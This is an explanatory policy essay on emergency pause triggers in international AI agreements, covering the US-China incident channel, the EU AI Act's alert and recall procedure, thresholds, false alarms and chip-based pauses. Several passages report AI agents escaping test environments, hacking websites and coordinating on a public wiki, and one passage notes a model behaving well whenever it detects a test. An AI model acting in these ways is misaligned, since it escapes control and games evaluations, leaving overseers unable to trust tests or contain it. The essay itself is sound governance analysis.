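# Emergency pause triggers in international AI agreements and their effect on political pressure

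## What an emergency trigger is and what exists so far

An emergency trigger is a condition that the members of an agreement set in advance. When it is met, the agreement permits or requires them to stop or limit some activity. In an international agreement on artificial intelligence, that activity would be work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The condition might be a failed safety test, or an AI system breaking into a hospital's computers without being told to. Supporters expect such triggers to reduce demands for harsher restrictions after an accident, while critics expect them to increase those demands.

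Nobody can check either expectation directly yet, because the United States and China, the two leading AI states, have no known binding agreement that contains such a trigger. The EU AI Act has its own alert procedure, but it does not bind the two governments to each other. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, which commits them to much less than a trigger would.

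### The basic terms

Suppose two neighbouring towns share a beach and agree to keep it open all summer, with one exception. When the waves pass two metres, the lifeguards raise a red flag and swimming stops until the water has stayed calmer for an hour. Waves above two metres are the emergency trigger. The stop is a pause, which in an AI agreement would mean a temporary stop to stated activities such as training a model, using it inside the company or releasing it. The hour of calmer water is a resumption condition, which someone must show has been met before the activity may restart. If the lifeguards instead roped off only the dangerous end, that would be an intervention, meaning any measure other than a pause that a trigger can start. For AI, examples are restricted access to a model, its recall, or an inspection.

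The red flag is also an escape clause, a treaty provision that lets a member depart from its obligations temporarily under stated conditions. The obligation here is the towns' promise to keep the beach open.

Without the red-flag rule, a child's drowning in August might bring angry parents to the council chamber and lead the council to fence off the beach until the following year. The fence would be an ad hoc restriction, improvised in response to events and outside any procedure the towns had agreed beforehand. The parents would be exerting political pressure, which means demands from voters, campaigns, firms or legislators that make it harder for a government to do nothing. The hope behind triggers is that a red flag on the day would have spared the town the fence, though red flags every other week might have persuaded the parents that the beach should never have opened.

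### Brakes and exits

Two quite different provisions can go by the name of "emergency clause", and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

Trade law provides the model for the brake. Members of the World Trade Organization promise to keep their tariffs below agreed ceilings, but an escape clause called the safeguard lets a member temporarily limit imports that seriously injure its producers. An AI agreement of this type would likewise allow development by default and stop it when a model crossed some threshold.

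In arms control, by contrast, restraint is the normal state and an emergency releases a country from it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, but Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Because the release is permanent, Article X is a withdrawal clause, related to but distinct from an escape clause, which suspends obligations for a time. An AI equivalent would be a treaty that capped the training of large models and let a member leave if, say, it caught a rival cheating.

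The same event can have opposite effects under the two provisions. If one country discovers a secret training run in another, everyone has a reason to stop under a brake but a reason to race under an exit. The political pressure to use each provision also comes from opposite sides, since campaigners for tighter limits want the brake used and the exit avoided. So if trade safeguards turn out to relieve political pressure, that is evidence about brakes but has little bearing on exits.

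The trade analogy is imperfect even for brakes. A government needs a trade safeguard because the treaty otherwise forbids it to raise the tariff. No treaty obliges the United States or China to let its companies train frontier models, so neither needs an international clause to permit a halt on its own soil. A brake in an AI agreement would have to be useful for some other reason, most obviously as assurance that the other side will stop too. Trade safeguards never had to provide that assurance, because an importing country can protect its steelworks while every other country leaves its own market open.

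### How to observe political pressure

Bills, polls and lobbying disclosures all give some indication of political pressure, but each is an imperfect measure. Bills are the easiest to count, but they take little effort to introduce and most bills in the US Congress die without a vote, so a rise in their number shows little more than that legislators see some advantage in being on record. Polls reach people who never write to a legislator, but the answers depend on the wording, and a respondent who favours "a pause" may not care enough to change their vote over it. Lobbying disclosures in the United States show who spent money and on which bills, but filers don't have to disclose which side they took, which is a problem when some firms lobby for a restriction and others against it.

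Public demands by politicians are weaker evidence of the same kind. In late November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, reposted an essay on superintelligence by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. She wrote that Congress's top priority must be to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. This is clearly political pressure, but one post by one member doesn't show how much of it there is.

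Measures that governments take outside agreed procedures are the most relevant evidence, but governments may take them for reasons unrelated to AI safety. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same week. A count of restrictions imposed outside any agreed AI procedure would include the US one, even though it seems to have owed more to rivalry over chips than to alarm about a dangerous model. A trigger tied to safety tests would probably not have prevented it.

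### Why cause is hard to establish

Even if the counting problem were solved, a worse one would remain. Governments pull triggers in the worst cases, so the bad outcomes that follow may come from the emergency rather than the trigger. Similarly, beaches see more rescues on red-flag days because the water is more dangerous, not because of the flags.

Comparing incidents where a government pulled the trigger with incidents where it didn't can be badly misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each point of severity in an AI incident leads to ten bills demanding restrictions, and pulling the trigger prevents twenty. The number of bills is then $10s - 20T$, where $s$ is severity and $T$ is 1 if the government pulls the trigger and 0 otherwise. A grave incident of severity 8 would lead to 80 bills, but the government pulls the trigger and the number falls to 60. A minor incident of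 severity 3 leads to 30 bills without the trigger. An observer who compares the two sees twice as many bills where the government used the trigger and concludes that triggers increase political pressure, even though this one cut the number of bills by a quarter. The gap is $10 \times (8 - 3) - 20 = 30$ bills because the difference in severity adds 50 and the trigger removes only 20.

A better approach is to compare incidents that barely met the condition with incidents that barely missed it, since these should be about equally severe. This requires a measurable condition, many incidents near the threshold, and officials who do not skew the measurement to get the result they prefer. Another is to track two countries through the same shock, one with an escape clause and one without. But countries choose their treaties, and a government that expects trouble at home has more reason to ask for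 an escape clause, so the two countries may have differed from the start.

An emergency clause can also change behaviour while it is unused, an effect that counting pulled triggers would miss. Companies may take more care to stay clear of the threshold, and a hesitant government may sign an agreement only because it contains the clause. There are no cases under an international trigger for frontier AI, so all the evidence has to come from other fields and is subject to the selection problem.

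### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the American proposal to Chinese officials, with Vice Premier He Lifeng as his counterpart, in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, a few days before Xi Jinping's state visit. Each country would notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides kept export controls on chips out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave a warm but unspecific account, describing "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during consultations on trade.

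ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments published the result on 26 September. The White House fact sheet, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The seventh of eight points in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) matches this almost clause for clause but uses "AI" throughout. According to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, but the Chinese text does not mention such an agreement. Since the two governments did not publish the same name for the technology, they were bound to take longer to agree on what counts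 as an incident.

They published no definition, and Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the fact sheet leaves open what would count as an incident. Stan also quoted Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A week after the summit, the Axios headline for Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still used the future tense, which suggests that the leaders had agreed to build a system but had not yet built it.

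Bessent gave his fullest account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Standard's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Those two items came from the American side, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the Chinese summary of September listed neither.

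Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", in Xinhua's wording, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent made the most concrete claim on CNBC the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

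That claim may not be reliable. VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. The same article reports that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. In any case, the understanding concerns the use of AI in war and would not pause the development of a model.

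### What the public record leaves out

An incident channel would become a working alarm if it had a threshold for sending an alert, a named office at each end, and an agreed response. As of 17 November, EconoTimes had found none of these in public statements. Stephen Wu, an investment manager AFP consulted for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident would mean "a stolen model", "an AI-enabled intrusion" or "a market crash". Each would require different people to handle the call and a quite different reply.

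The lack of an agreed response may matter most. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche imagined an incident like the 2026 hacking of websites by OpenAI agents, but involving sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A message could make things worse if the two governments had not agreed on what it meant.

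Reports from Shenzhen did not include any of this missing information. By early December, no reports had appeared of a separate session of the AI dialogue, so the November exchange both governments had announced may have consisted of the leaders' meeting. The two presidents are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The channel's condition is undefined, and the only known consequence of meeting it is a message, not a pause or an intervention. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence journal, classed the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. It stressed that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification and would not restrain AI development on either side.

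The Cold War precedents in that analysis show that a limited channel can expand over time, but also that one party can stop taking part. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. It took them until 1987 to agree on permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. In 2023, however, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement, called for. Still, any later trigger between the two countries would need something like this channel, because a government cannot act on an incident abroad that it has not heard about. A full treaty looks remote. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable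 future".

### The question in two parts

Whether a future agreement should contain a trigger depends on two questions that people tend to argue about at once. The first is factual and asks whether triggers lower or raise political pressure for harsher measures. The second is a judgment about whether that effect would be good or bad. Each question has two possible answers, so there are four possible positions. For example, someone who thinks frontier AI is already too dangerous to continue may accept that triggers calm the public and oppose them for that reason. Evidence from trade or global health can help answer the first question, but it cannot settle the second, which depends on how dangerous the technology is and how far one trusts governments to restrict it sensibly.

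| | This is good | This is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers lower pressure | A limited, temporary measure takes the place of a panicked ban | A limited, temporary measure takes the place of limits that the danger calls for |
| Triggers raise pressure | Public alarm wins protections that governments had put off | Public alarm wins restrictions harsher than the incident warranted |

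## How a trigger and the pause it starts are designed

Governments that want an emergency trigger for frontier AI have to agree on what evidence counts, how much is enough, who judges it, and whether a pause follows automatically. They also have to decide which activities stop, for how long, what must happen before work restarts, and how a member can leave. These details affect political pressure because the public will react differently to a trigger that stops two safe models a year than to one that stops a dangerous model once a decade.

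### An early template for companies

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), worked through many of these choices for companies rather than states. They wrote in the year OpenAI released GPT-4, when tests for dangerous capabilities were new and it was unclear what a company should do after a bad result. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to develop a biological weapon.
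2. If a model turns out to have such a capability, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, protects it from theft, works out why it failed and makes it safer.
5. Developers resume the paused work only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

Telling competitors matters because a company that paused alone would fall behind every time it tested honestly, which would give it a reason to test less.

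Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to get companies to take part. In the loosest version, companies pause voluntarily because of public pressure. Companies could also sign an agreement with each other, or all use the same auditor and promise to pause if any of its clients' models fails a test. In the strictest version, the law requires them to test and to pause.

When pauses are voluntary, public pressure is the only thing that makes a company stop. If pauses reassured the public, companies would lose their reason to keep pausing. A contract or a law would still bind them after the public had lost interest. But competitors who sign a contract to pause jointly may break antitrust law, so governments might have to write an exemption.

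In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The experts agreed on less than this suggests, because they could endorse the statement without settling the hardest question, which is how dangerous a capability must be. Alaga and Schuett's scheme leaves that question open, along with how similar two models must be before a failure in one stops the other. Companies might settle the question of similarity with a shared auditor, but Washington and Beijing would each have a strong reason to argue that its own models were quite unlike the one that failed.

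### What counts as a signal

Most proposals for international agreements start from training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Its main advantage is that inspectors can estimate it before the model exists. It also depends on chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers.

There is little agreement on the compute threshold, however. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed international thresholds ranging from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP. The EU AI Act uses $10^{25}$ to identify models with "systemic risk", and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports above $10^{26}$. The strictest proposal would cover models trained with 100,000 times less computation than the Biden order's threshold.

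Any fixed threshold also goes out of date, because better algorithms get more capability from the same computation. If efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a run just below a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP would produce a model that would have needed eight times as much computation when the threshold was set. Under one proposal reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, governments would meet at least once a year in Geneva to revise the threshold. Other researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that a limit on compute would not stop progress even if everyone obeyed it, since developers could still improve their data and algorithms.

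Capability tests measure the danger more directly but are harder to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a test's prompts can change the result considerably, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has said such tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also discuss Luca Righetti's argument that a high score is weaker evidence than a low one. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help anyone make a weapon, but a model that can answer them still may not be much use to a novice in a laboratory. Righetti would prefer a randomised trial of whether non-experts get further with the model than without it. A clear result might persuade a sceptical minister, but a trial takes time, which is a serious drawback in an emergency.

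A trigger's effect also depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose treaty proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety" instead. An inconclusive test would keep a model on hold under their rule but let it proceed under Righetti's assumption.

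Incidents are the evidence the public understands best, but they come late and someone has to notice them. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) describes how thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for developers as their own noticeboard between May and July. Four outside security experts traced 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. EU law obliges developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI did send the European Commission a report. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. She also said Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. A trigger tied to incidents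 would therefore depend partly on what journalists and volunteers happened to discover. Finke notes that someone who wanted restrictions to stay in place could also stage an incident.

### Where to set the threshold

Alaga and Schuett wanted a very high threshold because a pause is so intrusive that it should be rare. They also wanted to avoid missing dangerous models, which calls for a lower threshold, and they did not settle how to balance the two aims. *AI breakout time*, an essay on enforcing a pause, gives another reason for a low threshold. Existing models already help researchers build their successors, so the last fifth of the progress toward a dangerous capability should take less time than the fifth before it. If a pause begins late, a country that cheats is already close to that capability, and other countries have little time to catch the cheating.

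Two thresholds with different consequences could ease this conflict. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, took this approach in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). When a model crosses a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, its developer strengthens safeguards and tightens control of deployment. When a model crosses a "red line", the developer suspends development or deployment. The framework is voluntary, but it suggests that the idea of a graduated trigger would not be new to Chinese negotiators.

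In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the American researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a milder response than a halt. They want governments to specify when automating AI research would pose severe risks. If developers passed that point, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

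### False alarms and missed dangers

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose developers submit 20 frontier models a year and one of them is dangerous. The test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. In an average year it catches 0.9 dangerous models and flags $19 \times 0.1 = 1.9$ safe ones, which makes 2.8 alarms. The share of alarms that are true is

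$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 1.9} = \frac{0.9}{2.8} \approx 32\%.$$

So about two alarms in three would stop a safe model, even though the test is right about nine models in ten.

A government could act only when two independent tests both give a warning. Both would flag the dangerous model $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of the time and a given safe model only 1% of the time. The government could instead act when either test gives a warning. The three rules compare as follows.

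| Rule for an alarm | Alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true | Chance of missing a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 2.8 | 1.9 | 32% | 10% |
| Two tests must agree | 1.0 | 0.19 | 81% | 19% |
| Either of two tests is enough | 4.6 | 3.6 | 22% | 1% |

Requiring two tests to agree makes alarms much more believable but nearly doubles the chance of a miss. The gain is smaller if the tests aren't independent. If both use similar questions, or if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, the second test will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

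The share of true alarms also depends on how many models are dangerous. If five of the 20 were dangerous, the single test would give 4.5 true alarms and 1.5 false ones, so 75% would be true. A trigger that seems unreliable when few models are dangerous could become quite reliable as models grow more capable, even if the test stays the same. But by then, people might have learned to ignore it because of the early false alarms.

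False alarms and misses damage public trust in different ways. After several false alarms, companies can point to the money they lost for nothing, and voters may suspect that officials exaggerate. Misses are rarer, but each one probably does more harm, because people learn of the danger from an accident after officials told them the model was safe. They then have good reason to doubt the whole procedure and demand an ad hoc restriction instead. Nobody has measured either effect for an AI trigger, so it isn't clear how many false alarms would do as much damage as one miss.

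A successful pause can also look like a false alarm. If officials stop a dangerous model in time, the public sees the disruption but no disaster. Outsiders can tell a successful pause from a false alarm only through the investigation carried out during the pause, so governments have a political as well as a technical reason to publish the findings.

Combining the tests with two thresholds would reduce the harm from mistakes. A warning from the first test could delay a model's release for two weeks while a second team checks it, and only a second warning would start a full pause. In the example, this would cause about three short delays and one pause a year. The chance of failing to pause a dangerous model would still be 19%, but most safe models that set off a warning would be delayed by two weeks rather than several months.

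### Who decides

An automatic trigger doesn't depend on an official having the courage to act, and it lets each country know in advance what the other will do. But it starts a pause even when everyone can see the alarm is false, which would happen almost twice a year in the example with one test. A discretionary trigger lets officials use their judgment, but it also gives lobbyists and campaigners someone to pressure just when a pause may be needed.

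The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose combines an automatic trigger with a human decision to pause. Any training run that exceeded a compute threshold would automatically face strict oversight, including audits of the model and of the developer's information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Leaving that decision to people seems sensible because compute is a crude measure of risk, but it means the pause depends on reliable audits.

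A network also needs a rule for when its institutes disagree about whether to pause. If an American and a Chinese institute must both approve a pause, either can block it to protect its own country's companies. If one institute's approval is enough, either can use a pretext to stop the other country's companies. The treaty's supporters would also have to bring China into the network, since Scholefield and colleagues, writing in early 2025, named institutes in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada but none in China.

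### The European Union's alert and recall procedure

The EU AI Act contains the closest thing to a binding trigger that covers many states. It depends on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a simple majority of the members must agree, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

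After an alert, the Commission informs a board of member-state representatives and may then investigate. It can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it can also request measures "where necessary and appropriate". It may ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requesting measures, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

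Every step of this trigger is discretionary. The panel may send an alert, the Commission may investigate, and it may then request a measure. The Commission can also act without an alert. Neither article sets a time limit or specifies what a developer that withdrew a model must show to bring it back. The three strongest measures concern a model's availability on the market, not its training or its use inside a company. Yet the 2026 incidents that alarmed EU officials included agents that escaped from test environments. For those incidents, the Commission would have to rely on its power to request risk reduction.

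The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Later that month, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, asking about security, outside testing and monitoring. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a preliminary tool that the AI Office may follow with an evaluation if the answers are insufficient. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents.

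Another round of questions followed on 6 November, when the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. The scientific panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which does not mention a qualified alert. Virkkunen told journalists that requests for information always come first and that investigations were possible. The procedure may be working as designed, only slowly, but officials may also prefer to ask again when they have a choice. Four months of enforcement is too short a period to tell.

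The EU could agree on such a procedure because its members had already given the Commission authority over a common market. No body has comparable authority over the United States and China, so they would have to create one or let each government decide for itself.

### Which activities stop

Alaga and Schuett propose that when a model fails a test, its developer should pause training and fine-tuning, not release the model, restrict access to similar models already in use, and publish no related research. Restricting access works only if the developer still controls the model. Once the developer has released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can keep a copy, and recalling the model is almost impossible.

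What a pause should restrict depends on where the danger lies. If a model on sale can help people build weapons, restricting access is urgent, and halting training would not reduce the immediate danger. A ban on new releases, meanwhile, would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to automate its own research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) accordingly treats restricting training and restricting inference (running a finished model) as separate capacities that authorities may need.

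*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a simple way to halt training. A government would order companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for improving models. The project regards this as a stopgap until better measures are ready. The order would be relatively easy to defend politically, because users would keep their chatbots and companies would keep their revenue.

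*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out a regime that bans large training runs but permits inference on existing systems, on the grounds that they aren't catastrophically dangerous. That compromise may not remain available. If developers had already built catastrophically dangerous systems by the time a pause began, governments would have to monitor inference too, including on small clusters of chips. The later a pause begins, the more it has to interfere with ordinary use of AI, and the more people will notice it.

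### How long it lasts and what ends it

Alaga and Schuett would let a developer resume work only once it reaches certain safety thresholds. This suits a short pause after a specific failure, where the developer can show that it has fixed the fault. It is harder to say what would end a general limit on frontier AI, which is mainly what Finke's paper addresses. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute, roughly as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed. He then asks what should allow them to raise the cap, and calls this a relaxation condition.

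Finke judges each candidate mainly by whether it tracks the real risk, whether members can verify it, and how much freedom it leaves them. He also considers precedent in earlier treaties but gives it the least weight. His grades show that no candidate does well on all three main criteria:

| What would relax the limit | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Leaves members free |
|---|---|---|---|
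| No condition set in advance | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| An absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium |
| A condition that members specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High |

An end date is easy to check but has nothing to do with danger. Companies that expected the limit to lapse would prepare a burst of development for the following day, and lobbyists would know when to press governments. An absence of incidents is weak evidence that stronger models are safe, because it would mostly concern the weaker models that the agreement still allowed.

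Progress on safety is the most relevant condition for resuming work, but someone must define it. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge was opened to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the condition for resuming had been based on the closed test, the developer might have restarted work because of a result that did not hold up.

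A trigger could instead rely on a council of experts, but then the difficulty is choosing what to ask them. They might estimate the probability that unrestricted development would cause human extinction within 25 years, but a government more worried about unemployment could reject that estimate as irrelevant.

Finke recommends that the parties leave the conditions for relaxing the limits open at first. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would have to accept them jointly. If they failed to, they could agree on two more years or let the agreement end. This plan is weak because extension needs agreement and termination doesn't, so a member that wanted the limits gone could refuse every proposal. Finke suggests that approval by some of the members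 could be enough, which would help if the holdout were a small country but hardly if it were the United States or China.

A company whose approved model faces no new competitors during a pause has a good reason to prolong the pause by arguing that each proposed condition for ending it is too lax.

### Leaving early

Finke's plan also has an exit clause like those in arms control agreements, which would let a member withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He chose four months so that members would be free to respond before a country outside the agreement caught up. In his scenario, a country that was far behind obtains enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and starts to build a data centre. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. A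 member that gives notice the day building starts would therefore be released by the day the data centre could open.

The calculation assumes that members spot the construction immediately. If they noticed it two months late, they would still be bound for two months after the data centre opened. However, the newcomer would then need time to train a model. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that OpenAI probably took four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. If the newcomer needed as long, it would not have a trained model until eight to ten months after it began building, which leaves the members a reasonable margin.

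A longer notice period would give diplomats more time to talk a member out of leaving. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. He would leave the clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, because governments tend to interpret "extraordinary events" as they please. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Moscow in 2002, President Bush cited future attacks by terrorists and rogue states, none of them parties to the treaty.

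### Making a pause hold

A pause that nobody can verify will probably not last, because each side will suspect the other of training in secret. The most ambitious recent answer is the "hardwired pause", which more than two dozen researchers proposed in a working paper in October 2026. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised it for general readers in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which run approved models quickly but are of no practical use for training new ones. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones arrived. The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

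The plan relies on how few companies can make advanced chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, and it depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for mirrors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. A few governments could therefore halt production, and a secret factory could not currently replace it.

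New chips are easier to deal with than the huge number of training-capable chips already in use. In the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian argued that inspectors could find most of the chips already in use, because such expensive equipment leaves a long trail of sales and tax records. He also pointed out that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, and that a cheat would have to run about that many for months while hiding what they were doing.

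The pretence might be easier than that suggests, because the natural cover story is inference, which uses the same chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three methods, of which at least one would have to work before its author would trust inspectors to tell the difference:

- proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of a chip's computation;
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes;
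- recomputing outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01% of their capacity could carry hidden information.

The author knew of no working prototype that met any of these standards. Fithian also acknowledges that verification tools need more time. Limiting connections between chips so that nobody can combine them into a large cluster doesn't look like a reliable substitute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates chip-level limits of this kind as speculative and reports that start-ups already train models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers scattered across continents.

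Human inspectors could monitor AI companies until the hardware is ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors physical access to frontier AI companies and read-only access to their internal messages, code and computing records. Inspections could begin much sooner than chips could be changed, and might detect violations that no chip would reveal, such as automated AI research conducted despite a ban. But each country would have to let its main rival's inspectors into its most valuable companies.

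*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers and finds that a secret advance gets quicker the longer the pause lasts, because the supply of computing power keeps growing even when both sides comply. Suppose a secret project would need 12 months to reach the frontier with the chips it could divert today. If that supply doubled every year, a project started two years later would need only three months. The hardwired pause addresses this because the new chips can't be used for training, but better algorithms would still shorten the time.

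The hardwired pause is poorly suited to an emergency, though, because training would need to stop within days and replacing the world's AI chips would take far longer. The pause would also be slow to reverse, since developers could not resume training at scale until factories had made new training-capable chips. That would be a severe disruption to impose over an alarm with a 32% chance of being true. A quick order to stop training, with inspectors to check it, would suit such an alarm better. Governments could reserve the chip controls for a danger that several investigations had confirmed.

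Even the quick order needs preparation. *The Closing Window* envisages gathering AI chips in monitored data centres and closely tracking new production, which a government could not arrange in the week after an accident. The English version of the Berkeley authors' article, in Mint, warns that a pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips, and that Washington and Beijing may lack the patience to keep cooperating. Wesley Holliday, the philosopher among the three, told Nautilus that political willingness may be the hardest part, though he thought it could change quickly if cyberattacks began to cripple critical infrastructure.

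## The case that triggers relieve political pressure

Suppose two countries agree to let their companies keep developing frontier AI under shared safety rules, and an AI system then shuts down the computers of several hospitals in one of the countries. If the agreement has no emergency clause, that country's government must either do nothing, which its voters will resent, or break the agreement and impose whatever restrictions it can draft in a week. With a trigger, the government can instead halt the type of model involved for 60 days, tell the public what investigators are looking for, and stay in the agreement.

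This argument assumes that a government under enough pressure will give in by whichever route harms it least, even if the public doesn't calm down by itself. The designers of an agreement should therefore make sure that the least harmful route is a limited one. The other country also has less reason to retaliate, because it accepted the measure in advance and may want to use it later.

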